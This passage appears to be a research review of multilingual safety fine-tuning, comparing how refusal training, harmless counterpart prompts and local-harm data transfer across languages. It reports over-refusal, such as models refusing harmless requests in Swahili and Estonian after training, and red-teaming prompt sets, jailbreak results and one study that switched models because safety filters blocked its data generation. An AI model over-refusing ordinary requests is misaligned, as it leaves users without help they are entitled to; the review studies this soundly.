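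Lithuanian and Latvian are also related, but training on one did not help much in the other. After training on Lithuanian, the rate in Latvian was 13.8%, more than twice the rate after training on English. Similarity between languages may matter less than the model's proficiency in the language it is trained on.

### Refusals in the wrong language

The judges in this experiment decided only whether an answer was harmful. If someone asks a harmful question in Slovak and the model refuses in English, the answer counts as safe, even though it may be useless to a person who doesn't read English. The RefusEU refusals explain why a request is dangerous and what could follow from it. Some of the harmful prompts are about suicide and self-harm, where that explanation may be the most important part of the answer.

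The 70B model nearly always answered in the user's language, whatever the mix. The main exception was Italian after balanced training, when 86% of answers were in the right language. The 8B model sometimes answered in the wrong language before training, and generally did so more often afterward. The averages below come from the figures for individual languages, because two of the printed averages do not match them.

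| Training data for the 8B model | Answers in the user's language, higher-resource | Answers in the user's language, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 97% | 84% |
| Balanced | 67% | 70% |
| No English | 76% | 64% |
| Higher-resource only | 92% | 69% |
| English only | 87% | 49% |

After English-only training, 23% of the answers to Slovak prompts were in Slovak, down from 74%. The share of answers in the prompt's language also fell by about 40 percentage points or more for Czech, Slovenian and German.

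By these figures, at most 49% of the 8B model's answers to prompts in lower-resource languages can have been both safe and in the right language after English-only training. After balanced training, the share was at least 64%, even if every harmful answer was in the user's language. By this stricter measure, the balanced mix was better for speakers of lower-resource languages. It was worse in the higher-resource languages, mainly because the model answered French prompts in French only 22% of the time, although the mix contained as much French as English. Krasnodębska and colleagues do not explain the low rate for French.

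Some of the 8B models may have looked safe partly because they answered in a different language from the prompt. After French training, the model answered prompts in the six lower-resource languages in the right language only 16% of the time, and 3.5% of its answers were harmful. After Italian training, the figures were 83% and 14.5%. Krasnodębska and colleagues warn that forcing a small model to stay in the user's language can make it less safe. But switching does not guarantee safety. The model trained on Lithuanian rarely used the right language when answering prompts in the other five lower-resource languages, and about 16% of those answers were harmful.

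They also tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, which gave harmful answers to at most 2% of prompts in any language. It almost always refused in English with the same short sentence and answered only about 1% of the German prompts in German.

### General performance and over-refusal

Knowledge scores hardly changed. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested the models on Global MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, in nine of the 12 training languages and two others, Chinese and Korean. The balanced mix lowered the average score by 0.3 points in the 8B model and 0.2 in the 70B model, slightly more than the other mixes did. No language lost as much as one point. But the exam was not available in Slovak, Slovenian or Latvian, so it covered only half of the lower-resource languages.

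Training reduced performance more on the everyday writing prompts. A model judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 for fluency and for correctness, meaning whether they did what the prompt asked. In the lower-resource languages, the 70B model's correctness fell from 4.15 before training to 3.31 with the balanced mix, and to between 3.5 and 3.7 with the other three mixes. Its correctness in Latvian fell from 4.04 to 2.58 with the balanced mix. Fluency rose in five of the six languages. The declines in correctness are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion, based on Global MMLU, that multilingual training can improve safety without degrading general performance.

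The 8B model did poorly in these languages from the start. Its correctness score fell from about 2.1 to 1.7 with the balanced mix and to 1.1 with English only, while its fluency score rose from about 2.0 to 2.5 with both. Some series of figures are identical in the fluency and correctness tables, which looks like a copying error, so the scores may be unreliable, especially those for the 8B model. Translating the prompt into English and the answer back gave better results in these languages than letting the 8B model answer directly.

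Krasnodębska and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, although training only on refusals makes it a particular risk. The 70B model's writing scores are consistent with some over-refusal, because a polite refusal to rephrase a sentence is fluent but does not do the task. But misinterpreting the prompt would produce similar scores, so distinguishing the two would require reading the answers.

### Whether toxicity transfers more easily than refusal

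English-only training had much better results in an older experiment. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained several multilingual models with DPO on 24,576 English pairs. Each pair had a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same text, where toxic means insulting, hateful or obscene. They gave the models the beginnings of texts in 17 languages, generated 25 continuations of each, and measured the share of beginnings with at least one toxic continuation. For mGPT, which has 1.3 billion parameters, this share fell from 46.8% to 3.9%.

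The larger models improved less, probably because the researchers trained less than 2% of the adjustable weights in models of that size. In Llama 3 8B, toxicity fell from 64.2% to 20.1%. In mGPT, it fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. The continuations also became less fluent in every model, by an automatic measure.

Li and colleagues examined mGPT's internal workings to find out why English data had worked in so many languages. They found 36 neurons, out of nearly 200,000, that promoted toxic words in several languages at once. DPO had made these neurons less active, and manually reducing their activity cut the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. English training worked better in languages that mGPT represented more like English. The researchers measured this similarity by how accurately they could match sentences with their English translations using only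 the model's internal states. This accuracy had a correlation of 0.73 with the reduction in toxicity.

Experiments on refusal from the same period found much less transfer. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on translations of the same safety data, one language at a time. Training on a higher-resource language made the model safer only in higher-resource languages, and training on a lower-resource one did not help in either group. Li and colleagues therefore suggested that transfer depends on the task. This is plausible, since avoiding toxic words may only require the model to suppress a few concepts that its languages share, whereas refusing a request requires it to understand what the user wants, recognise that it is harmful and decline.

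Two recent papers disagree about which of these steps fails. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues that models recognise harm in low-resource languages but do not act on it. In six such languages, the models refused 43.9% of harmful prompts and 9.9% of harmless ones before any intervention, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that harmful prompts in low-resource languages are only weakly connected to the internal patterns that models use for safety in English. This correlational evidence would put the problem at an earlier step.

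The RefusEU results also weaken the contrast between toxicity and refusal. In the 8B model, refusal training in English alone transferred well to the other 11 languages, at least by harmful-answer rate. The 8B model trained this way also did best on RTP-LX, the toxicity test that Li and colleagues had used, with 1.0% harmful answers against 2.2% after balanced training. Krasnodębska and colleagues report toxicity results only for the 8B model. A toxicity test would have been most informative for the 70B model, because refusal transferred worst from English there.

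Differences in languages and starting models could explain much of the disagreement. Shen and colleagues' lower-resource languages included Hausa, Igbo and Kamba, which have far less training text than Slovak or Latvian. Li and colleagues tested no low-resource languages because their toxicity scorer didn't cover them. The RefusEU models had also refused harmful requests before other developers removed that behaviour. Restoring it with English examples may be much easier than teaching it to a model for the first time.

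### Experiments that come closer to a fixed number

In general preference tuning, *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024) found that multilingual performance improved with both the number of languages in the training data and the total number of examples. To separate these effects for safety data, an experiment would have to hold the number of safety examples fixed while changing how they are divided among languages. Recent studies come close to this design but do not fully match it.

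In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) translated 802 English examples, each a harmful prompt with a refusal, into other languages. They then compared training on the English data alone with training on the English data plus the translations. In both cases they changed only about 0.5% of the model's weights, chosen because they affect refusals in English. On MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in several languages, training on English alone lowered Llama 3.1 8B's harmful-answer rate from 31.5% to 11.0% but raised Gemma 2 9B's from 10.9% to 23.5%. With the translations added, the rates were 2.2% for Llama and 1.6% for Gemma. The researchers do not say that they kept the number of examples equal, and adding translations would normally increase it.

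Their second experiment is more useful here. They left one language at a time out of the training data for Llama 3.1 8B and tested the model in that language. Without Bengali data, the harmful-answer rate in Bengali still fell from around 70% to between 13% and 15% on two tests. With Bengali included, it fell to 0.6% on one and 6.0% on the other. Leaving out one of several languages reduces the total amount of data only modestly, so most of that difference probably comes from the missing Bengali examples. Neuwinger and colleagues found smaller differences, with similar gains in languages included in training and languages left out.

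Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, varied the language of harmless training data that contained no safety examples. They translated the same data into nine languages and fine-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on it. In some combinations of training and test language, the models became four times as likely to comply with harmful requests. Neither general capability scores nor English-only safety tests tracked these changes.

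## Experiments that add harmless counterparts to the safety data

In the RefusEU training data, every prompt is harmful and every preferred answer is a refusal. A model can fit such data by learning which intentions are harmful or by learning which words tend to come before a refusal.

Matched harmless prompts make the cruder rule fail. Suppose one training prompt asks for a message that persuades the user's grandmother to send her bank password, and the model should refuse. Another asks for a message that persuades her to send her soup recipe, and the model should help. Words such as "persuades" and "grandmother" fit both prompts equally well, so the model has to use the difference between a bank password and a soup recipe to predict the right response.

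### How refusal becomes tied to wording

*Refuse without Refusal* treats a prompt $x$ as carrying two signals:

$$\phi(x) = \phi_{\text{sem}}(x) + \phi_{\text{surf}}(x)$$

Here $\phi_{\text{sem}}$ is what the user wants and $\phi_{\text{surf}}$ is the wording. The split is a way of thinking about training and doesn't imply that the network stores the two separately. In many safety datasets, the answers open with the same stock refusal. Training links that refusal to the typical wording of harmful prompts, so a harmless prompt with similar wording can trigger it.

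In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each harmful training prompt and keep the rest. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open the cabinet and retrieve the documents legally. They then took a version of Llama 3 that no longer refused harmful requests and trained it only on refusals. Before training, the model refused 3.6% of the cleaned-up prompts. Afterward, it refused all of them, along with 96.4% of much looser paraphrases. When they added harmless data and weighted each harmless example four times as heavily as each refusal, the model still refused 71.4% of the cleaned-up prompts.

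*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) offers an explanation based on how a training step on one prompt changes the model's answers to other prompts. Throughout training, steps on toxic prompts had a particularly strong effect on answers to harmless prompts that sound toxic. After SFT on toxic prompts with refusals, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters resisted over 90% of harmful prompts but also refused more than 20% of the harmless ones that sounded toxic.

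### Experiments that isolate the harmless prompts

Xue and colleagues also compared two kinds of harmless training data. One was about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, and the other was only 248 prompts made by removing the harm from the harmful training prompts. The averages below are for the same Llama 3 model and come from the rates they report on three harmful and five harmless test sets.

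| Training data | Harmful-answer rate | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4% | 6.5% |
| Refusals and Alpaca | 0.5% | 89.6% |
| Refusals and 248 matched prompts | 4.4% | 28.5% |

The matched prompts did far better than the Alpaca data with about a ninetieth as many examples, though the model became slightly less safe. They did not bring refusals of harmless prompts below the untrained model's level, although the paper's text claims they did. The Alpaca result is suspiciously bad, since that model refused 96% of ordinary school mathematics problems. Bianchi and colleagues used a similar amount of Alpaca data and saw almost no change on ordinary tasks. Matched prompts would probably have a smaller advantage over a better-tuned general mix.

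In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tried a harder version of the problem, in which the harmful and harmless prompts share a topic. They wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. After they added matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to the training data, refusals of harmless prompts in new pairs fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, and refusals of harmful ones fell from 91.9% to 87.7%. Out of 1,539 prompts of each kind, the model refused about 443 fewer harmless prompts and 64 fewer harmful ones. The datasets also differed in other ways, so the pairs may not account for the whole change.

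In contrast, the older paper *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (2024) reports that Llama 7B was less safe when its training data included answers to harmless prompts containing toxic words. Under some settings, it also began to answer in languages other than English. A model with no safety training wrote the added answers, so their quality may have been the problem.

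### How MSafeTemp is built

MSafeTemp, which Neuwinger and colleagues published in October 2026, applies the same idea to 44 languages. They started with 2,500 harmful English prompts from WildGuardMix, a publicly available safety dataset. Most of these prompts are long and written to trick a model into complying. They used 2,000 of the prompts for training and kept 500 for testing, along with every variant of each. They also built a separate test in 60 languages from 200 short, direct prompts in HarmBench, another public collection.

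Translating harmful prompts with a language model is awkward because a well-trained model often refuses to do it. Neuwinger and colleagues get around this by taking the harmful words out first. Here is how the method would work on the grandmother example, with German as the target language:

| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | Write a message that persuades my grandmother to send me her bank password. |
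| Template | Write a message that persuades my grandmother to send me [item]. |
| Translated template | Schreib eine Nachricht, die meine Oma überredet, mir [item] zu schicken. |
| Harmful version | Schreib eine Nachricht, die meine Oma überredet, mir ihr Bankpasswort zu schicken. |
| Harmless version | Schreib eine Nachricht, die meine Oma überredet, mir ihr Suppenrezept zu schicken. |

Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT wrote and translated the prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B checked the results. Each prompt has a main template and two paraphrases in every language, with up to five harmful versions of each. Gemma wrote every version in full instead of inserting words into a template, because many languages change word endings to fit the sentence. A smaller set of harmful prompts names local groups, events and institutions.

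Harmless versions were much harder to produce than harmful ones. The judge rejected about 1% of the harmful versions for the training languages but 48% of the harmless candidates. In the HarmBench set, about three quarters of the rejected candidates that were meant to be harmless were still unsafe, presumably because some requests stay harmful whatever goes in the slot.

Neuwinger and colleagues divided the accepted harmless prompts into "direct" prompts, which a model can answer in full, and "bounded" prompts, where the purpose is legitimate but a complete answer would reveal something dangerous. An example of a bounded prompt might be a question about how pickpockets work from someone who wants to avoid them. The training answers to bounded prompts help while leaving out the dangerous detail. The over-refusal tests use only direct prompts, because refusing a bounded one is not clearly a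 mistake.

### The training mix

The SFT mix contains about 2.26 million examples. Some types of example count for more in training than their share of the mix, so the table also gives their weight. The last column shows the answer pairs collected for Apertus-8B's DPO stage, which followed SFT.

| Part of the mix | SFT examples | Weight in SFT | DPO pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts with refusals | 207,792 | 10.5% | 5,088 |
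| Harmless counterparts with answers | 201,024 | 16.0% | 53,184 |
| General instructions | 1,851,189 | 73.5% | 0 |

Safety data therefore makes up about 9% of examples. Neuwinger and colleagues removed from the general data any answers that open with a refusal, so this figure is more meaningful than in mixes where general answers may also contain refusals.

The harmless counterparts include 25,103 one-sentence requests such as "Write…" or "Explain…". Without them, nearly every short request in the safety data would have ended in a refusal, and the model might have learned to treat shortness as a sign of harm. Harmless counterparts therefore have to match the harmful prompts in form as well as vocabulary.

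### Results after SFT and DPO

Neuwinger and colleagues trained two versions of Apertus, an open Swiss model, on the full mix. They trained Olmo and Llama on a sample of 400,000 examples with the same proportions. The developers of all four models had already fine-tuned them. Each cell in the table gives the percentages before this training, after SFT and after DPO. The rates of harmful answers and over-refusal are averages over the languages of the HarmBench test. MMLU is a broad knowledge exam, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

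| Model | Harmful answers | Over-refusal | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 → 3.0 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 13.4 → 6.3 | 61.6 → 60.1 → 61.7 | 63.3 → 50.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3 → 3.0 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 13.5 → 6.0 | 70.2 → 63.1 → 64.0 | 80.2 → 72.8 → 72.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 → 4.3 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 28.4 → 19.8 | 67.1 → 60.6 → 62.3 | 83.0 → 75.6 → 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 → 1.7 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 14.1 → 5.3 | 72.0 → 65.2 → 63.6 | 84.0 → 67.9 → 68.5 |

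Both Apertus models gave fewer harmful answers and fewer wrong refusals after training than before. The newer one had more room to improve because it had been overcautious. For the older one, the 95% confidence intervals for over-refusal before and after training overlap slightly (8.1% to 12.8% and 4.6% to 8.5%), so over-refusal probably fell, but it is uncertain by how much.

After training, Olmo gave fewer harmful answers in languages other than English but refused many more harmless requests in them. Before training, it rarely gave harmful answers in English (1.3%) but often did in other languages, where it refused few requests of any kind. Training taught it to refuse in those languages, but not to do so accurately. Over-refusal rose from 0.3% to 45.1% in Swahili and from 0.4% to 43.6% in Estonian. In English it was 10.3% before training, 10.3% after SFT and 10.1% after DPO, so a developer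 who tested over-refusal only in English would have missed the increase.

Results on OR-Bench, whose prompts are in English, were nearly the opposite. SFT cut Olmo's refusal rate from 52.5% to 26.4%, but DPO raised it back to 49.8%. Apertus-8B's rate fell from 82.6% to 27.4% after SFT, then rose to 34.6% after DPO. DPO therefore reduced over-refusal on prompts built like the training data but sometimes increased it on prompts from other sources.

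All four models also refused harmless requests inside jailbreaks more often after training than before. The refusal rate rose from 5.3% to 8.5% for Apertus-8B and from 10.0% to 21.3% for Olmo. But harmful answers to jailbreaks fell from 22–32% to at most 1%. Many developers would accept that tradeoff, since few people put a harmless request inside a jailbreak.

### Why DPO on the model's own answers may reduce over-refusal

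For the DPO stage, each model answered the training prompts several times, and GPT-OSS-120B labelled the answers. For a harmful prompt, the researchers kept a pair if the model had produced both a refusal and an unsafe answer. For a harmless prompt, they preferred a helpful answer to a refusal. If the model had not refused on its own, they instructed it to refuse and used that refusal.

The resulting dataset was lopsided because the model hardly ever complied with harmful prompts after SFT. Most of those prompts therefore yielded no pair, and 91% of the pairs train the model to answer harmless prompts. RefusEU has no pairs of this kind.

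Unlike SFT, DPO also shows the model an answer to avoid, which in most of these pairs is an unnecessary refusal. Neuwinger and colleagues added a small SFT term for the preferred answer, which discourages training from lowering the loss by making both answers less likely.

In the SFT stage, Gemma wrote the answers. Using the model's own answers may help because both answers in a pair then have a similar style, so the main difference left to learn is whether to help or refuse. López-Ávila and colleagues found some support for this idea using a different training method. When they replaced another source's helpful answers with checked answers from the model itself, over-refusal on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%.

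None of the MSafeTemp runs separates these explanations, but one comparison suggests that the lopsided pairs are not enough on their own to reduce over-refusal. When the researchers left the general data out of SFT, DPO barely changed over-refusal in Apertus-8B (12.5% to 12.2%) and raised it in Apertus 1.5 (10.9% to 13.2%). With the general data included, DPO reduced it from 13.5% to 7.7% in Apertus-8B and from 15.6% to 9.9% in Apertus 1.5. These runs started from the base models, before their developers' fine-tuning.

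### Languages absent from training

The HarmBench test covers 16 languages that are not in the training data. The table gives the harmful-answer rates, excluding English, before training and after both stages.

| Model | 43 training languages | 16 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |

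Some of the 16 have close relatives in the training data. Bosnian, for example, is very similar to Croatian and Serbian. But Basque has no known relatives, and in Apertus-8B its rate fell from 13.7% to 1.7%. Zulu was the main exception for that model, improving only from 12.4% to 9.7%. Languages included in training didn't always improve either. Olmo's rate in Amharic, for example, rose from 5.8% to 23.1%.

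Apertus-8B's average over-refusal rate across the 16 languages fell slightly, from 6.9% to 5.7%, but in Basque, Irish and Welsh the rate at least tripled, to between 10% and 12%. The ability to refuse seems to have carried over to these three languages more readily than the ability to recognize when a request shouldn't be refused.

### What the general data contributed

Neuwinger and colleagues tested removing only the general data from the mix, so we can't tell from the MSafeTemp results how much the harmless counterparts contributed. The best evidence on that question still comes from Xue and colleagues and López-Ávila and colleagues.

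During SFT, general data did not dilute the effect of the safety data here, although it seemed to in Cohere's experiment. The Apertus-8B base model gave harmful answers to 3.3% of prompts after SFT with general data and 3.0% without it. The general data also protected other abilities, since the model's MMLU score was 59.1% with it and 52.6% without it.

Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the quality of their general data caused part of the loss on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, and their runs give this some support. The Apertus 1.5 base model fell from 67.6% to 58.0% with the full mix but only to 66.8% without the general data. The older Apertus lost about five points with or without the general data. In the base versions of Olmo, Llama and Qwen3.5, training without the general data left the score unchanged or raised it by up to about five points. Safety data is therefore unlikely to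 be the main cause of the loss.

Another likely cause is that the new training overwrote some of what the developers had added late in their own training. Olmo scored 77.1% on GSM8K after its developers' first fine-tuning stage, and the finished model scored 83.0%. After SFT on the MSafeTemp mix, both versions scored about 76%. Developers might avoid much of this loss by adding safety data during the original fine-tuning instead of training a finished model again.

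### Whether the harmless prompts are harmless

The human check of the labels consisted of 15 sets of ratings covering 11 languages. Raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, disagreed with 19%, and were unsure about or skipped the rest. The English and German raters accepted 158 of 160 labels of both kinds, so raters for the other nine languages accepted only about 53% of the harmless labels.

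Translation may have made some prompts sound worse, or the raters may have applied stricter standards. The study had only one or two raters per language, too few to distinguish between these explanations. The two Ukrainian raters agreed on only 27 of 40 prompts.

Harmful prompts mislabelled as harmless make over-refusal look worse than it is, both here and in OR-Bench, so the ideal refusal rate on either test may be above 0%. A more worrying possibility is that the training data contains the same mistakes, since the same process produced it. The models would then have learned to answer some requests that people consider harmful, and tests that label those requests harmless would count those answers as correct.

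The automatic judging also adds some uncertainty, because GPT-OSS-120B labelled the DPO pairs and a safety model from the same family judged the final results. Training may therefore have favoured answers that this family of models tends to rate well. To check this, Neuwinger and colleagues had models from another family judge 5,000 answers by Apertus-8B and Llama. The overall fall in harmful answers held up, as did the rises and falls in over-refusal of more than two points. When the team counted only complete refusals, most of the over-refusal after SFT disappeared, so the models were mostly hedging or answering in part. The check did not include Olmo, which had the largest increase in over-refusal.

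## Harms recognised everywhere and harms that depend on local context

Some of the people who checked MSafeTemp's "harmless" prompts told Neuwinger and colleagues that a doubtful prompt might be harmful in a particular context. A question may also be routine in one country and illegal or deeply insulting in another, so a developer who trains one model for many countries has to decide whose view of harm goes into the data. The developer also needs to know whether a model that has learned to refuse universally recognised harms will refuse local ones too, or whether it needs separate examples of them.

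### The Aya Red-teaming dataset

Much of the evidence comes from Aya Red-teaming, the collection of prompts from which Aakanksha and colleagues built their safety examples. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The researchers paid native speakers of eight languages to write around 900 harmful prompts in each language, translate them into English and label each one as a global or a local harm.

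A global harm, by their definition, is one that people across the world recognise as harmful. Fully understanding a local harm takes deeper knowledge of a culture or its history. It may target a particular group, or depend on local vocabulary or something specific to a community. The instructions to annotators give a question about how to build a bomb as the example of a global harm. One example of a local harm is a mother's question about how to make sure her "little monkey" grows up healthy, because the word is affectionate in some languages but very offensive in Persian.

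The full dataset has 7,419 prompts, 34% of them local.

| Language | Prompts | Labelled local |
|---|---|---|
| Filipino | 1,009 | 49% |
| French | 813 | 45% |
| English | 987 | 42% |
| Spanish | 782 | 35% |
| Hindi | 915 | 34% |
| Russian | 1,007 | 26% |
| Serbian | 1,006 | 24% |
| Arabic | 900 | 19% |

The annotators worked from a list of nine categories, including bullying, hate speech, self-harm and violence. The list has no category for fraud or hacking, so results based on these prompts are mostly about abuse, discrimination and physical harm.

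### What the local label measures

The person who wrote each prompt also labelled it as harmful either universally or only in specific cultures or languages. This was evidently hard, since according to the instructions "many submissions" contained incorrect answers to this question, and annotators should spend a moment considering it. The share of harms labelled as local in each language therefore depends partly on how its annotators understood the question, so the gap between Arabic and Filipino is weak evidence that local harms are more than twice as common in Filipino.

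The label also covers several kinds of prompt. One Filipino prompt asks why the Badjao shouldn't be educated. The Badjao are an indigenous group whom the Philippine education system has left out. Anyone who knows this can see the harm. Another prompt asks for instructions for seppuku, a Japanese form of ritual suicide. A model that already refuses to explain suicide methods only needs to know what the word means to refuse this request too.

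The instructions classify a question about the best way to consume marijuana as local because many countries allow marijuana. A model can extend a general rule against discrimination to the Badjao once it knows who they are, but no general rule can tell it what the law is where the user lives. Transfer from global to local harms is therefore plausible for local groups and words, but much less plausible for local laws and norms.

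### Training on one type of harm at a time

Aakanksha and colleagues trained separate versions of their model on the global safety examples alone, the local ones alone, or both. The table gives results for the 15% safety mix on prompts that native speakers wrote in six languages, with GPT-4 as the judge. Each cell shows the rate of harmful answers and, in brackets, the reduction relative to the base model.

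| Method and test prompts | Global examples only | Local examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, local prompts | 11.4% (56.7%) | 10.9% (58.6%) | 10.5% (60.1%) |
| SFT, global prompts | 12.7% (64.8%) | 11.0% (69.5%) | 12.6% (65.1%) |
| DPO after SFT, local prompts | 10.7% (59.3%) | 7.6% (71.1%) | 10.6% (59.7%) |
| DPO after SFT, global prompts | 12.2% (66.2%) | 8.0% (77.8%) | 12.9% (64.3%) |

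Under DPO, the model trained only on local examples did best on both types of harm by a clear margin. Under SFT the differences were small, and on local prompts all three versions were within a percentage point of each other. Local harm fell by more than half even in the models trained only on global examples, so a model seems to apply much of what it learns from one type to the other.

Training on the combined data reduced local harm by less than global harm, and Aakanksha and colleagues concluded that local harms are slightly harder to reduce. That conclusion depends on comparing the reductions rather than the final rates. Judging from the figures, the base model gave harmful answers to about 26% of local prompts and 36% of global ones. After SFT and DPO on the combined data, the rates were 10.6% and 12.9%, so the model still did better on local prompts.

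French was an exception. Harmful answers to French prompts fell overall but became more common for prompts about local harms. Aakanksha and colleagues call this curious and leave it for further research. The increase may not be specific to local harms, because the DPO stage also made the model less safe in French on the translated prompts.

### Why local examples might have worked better

Surprisingly, the model did better under DPO when the researchers left out the global examples, possibly because the local prompts are more varied. They name particular groups, places and customs, while global prompts in six languages may repeat the same few requests. Many local prompts also combine a familiar harm with a local target. For example, one Hindi prompt is a request for ways to threaten Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, so that they leave school. Learning to refuse it could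 teach the model something about threats in general.

The single-type and combined runs may also have used different numbers of safety examples. The full safety set grew from equal numbers of global and local prompts, but neither the paper nor its appendix gives the number of examples for the single-type runs. If each used only the examples of its own type, it had roughly half as many as the combined run. Keeping the safety share at 15% would then have required cutting the general data by about half as well.

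Elsewhere in the paper, Aakanksha and colleagues suggest that the training data contains more global than local examples. If so, the local-only run may have had the fewest safety examples of any run, and the number of examples could not explain its lead.

They also suggest that GPT-4 may be poorly calibrated on culturally sensitive answers. Native speakers found about twice as many harmful answers as GPT-4 did, but the published comparison pools local and global prompts, so it can't show whether GPT-4 misses more local harm. If GPT-4 does, the local results are less reliable, but that would not explain why local-only training also did best on global prompts.

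Almost all of the local-only model's advantage appeared in the DPO stage. DPO cut its harmful-answer rates by about three points on both types of prompt, but slightly raised the combined model's rates. DPO learns from the contrast between two answers, so one possible but untested explanation is that the candidate answers to local prompts differed more clearly in safety.

With at least 1,400 local and 3,300 global prompts in the test set, the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the DPO gaps. But the paper reports only one result per condition, so it is unclear how much the results would change if the researchers repeated the training. A cleaner experiment would use the same number of local, global and general examples in every comparison and train several models on each mix. Until someone runs it, these results are a good reason to include local examples, but they give little support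 for leaving out global ones.

### Translated and localised versions of the same request

MSafeTemp allows a closer comparison because it contains both translated and localised versions of the same harmful requests. In the localised versions, a real local group, organisation or event replaces a generic phrase. For example, a Polish version of the earlier request for a grandmother's bank password might ask for her PESEL, the national identity number. To find suitable local material, Neuwinger and colleagues had Gemma write a "cultural card" for nearly every language and had a Gemini model check each one. Human raters gave the prompts an average of 4.46 out of 5 for cultural fit.

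The effect of localisation depended on the model. On the HarmBench-based test, averaged over 58 languages, most of the seven leading open models gave fewer harmful answers to the localised prompts. The rate of harmful answers fell from 13.1% to 5.9% for Apertus-70B, but rose from 10.1% to 12.4% for Apertus-8B. It also rose from 21.9% to 27.3% for the smaller Olmo-3-7B, which was tested separately.

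These versions also differ in wording, because Gemma could rephrase a request to fit the new name. Neuwinger and colleagues therefore ran another test, in twelve languages, that kept the wording fixed and changed only what filled the slot. Local names made little difference to the rate of harmful answers in this test. Apertus-8B gave harmful answers to 11.2% of the generic prompts and 13.1% of the localised ones, and Olmo-3.1-32B to 14.0% and 13.3%.

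However, the localised and translated prompts often exposed different failures. Of the harmful behaviours that at least one set elicited, both sets elicited only 45% in one model and 40% in the other. Neuwinger and colleagues conclude that localised prompts expose failures that translated prompts miss.

There may be a simpler explanation. Another analysis in the same study shows that swapping one generic phrase for another also often changes whether a model refuses. At least 60% of each model's unsafe answers came from templates that elicited them with some generic phrases but not with others. Two different sets of generic prompts might therefore overlap just as little, but the experiment didn't compare any. Its results support testing several versions of each request, but don't show that local names have a special effect.

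All of these localised prompts also come from requests that were already harmful in English, and they keep the original label. They can test whether a model protects a local target, but not whether it recognises content that is harmful only in one country. Neuwinger and colleagues add that the original label may understate the harm when a prompt names a local extremist group or uses a regional slur.

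Training on MSafeTemp reduced harmful answers to the localised prompts as well as the translated ones. After SFT and DPO, the rate on localised prompts fell from 11.4% to 0.1% for Apertus-8B and from 13.1% to 0.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Both models ended with a lower rate on the localised prompts than on the translated ones.

### Indonesian safety data

Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) started from the norms of a single country in *IndoSafety*, combining general safety prompts with prompts about specifically Indonesian risks, such as insults to local religions and misuse of Pancasila, the state ideology, to justify abuses. They translated the general prompts from English and then edited them by hand, for example replacing American names and identity numbers with Indonesian ones. For the Indonesian risks, they wrote 321 prompts and used QwQ-32B to generate more, which they checked. They chose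 this model because the safety filters of more capable models blocked the work.

They set aside 500 prompts for testing and produced versions of them in colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages. The training set was the other 2,014 prompts, in formal Indonesian, paired with safe answers by GPT-4o. Slightly under half of these prompts concern Indonesian risks. They fine-tuned Sailor2-8B, a Southeast Asian model, because it had given the most unsafe answers of the ten models they tested. The table shows its unsafe answers before and after training, calculated from the counts they report.

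| Test language | General harms | Indonesian risks |
|---|---|---|
| Formal Indonesian | 38% → 6% | 46% → 9% |
| Colloquial Indonesian | 29% → 6% | 43% → 4% |
| Javanese | 36% → 8% | 49% → 12% |
| Sundanese | 33% → 8% | 44% → 12% |

Training in formal Indonesian also made the model much safer in Javanese and Sundanese. Misinformation was the hardest category to improve. In formal Indonesian, the model still gave unsafe answers to 15 of the 54 misinformation prompts, and these answers made up almost half of its remaining failures. This may be because the model needs correct knowledge to avoid false claims, and a few thousand safety examples can't supply it.

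General performance hardly changed. On six Indonesian benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the largest loss was 0.9 points, and one score rose slightly. But Azmi and colleagues did not test for over-refusal, even though every training prompt was harmful. GPT-4o also both wrote the training answers and judged the results, which may have biased the results in the trained model's favour.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* provides some evidence on why general training might help with Indonesian risks. It tested classifiers trained, mainly on higher-resource languages, to recognise harmful prompts from a model's internal states. On IndoSafety, the best classifier for Gemma reached 90.2% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts), while the best for Llama reached only about 71%. These figures don't separate the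 Indonesian risks from the general harms that make up most of IndoSafety, so they are only indirect evidence of transfer to local harms.

### Singlish safety data

Singlish is an English creole from Singapore with influences from Malay, Tamil and several varieties of Chinese. For *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) inserted comments from a Singaporean forum and Singapore-based sections of Reddit into prompts, instead of translating English safety data. They trained SEA-Lion, an 8-billion-parameter model for Southeast Asian languages, on 25,000 examples split equally between safe and unsafe prompts.

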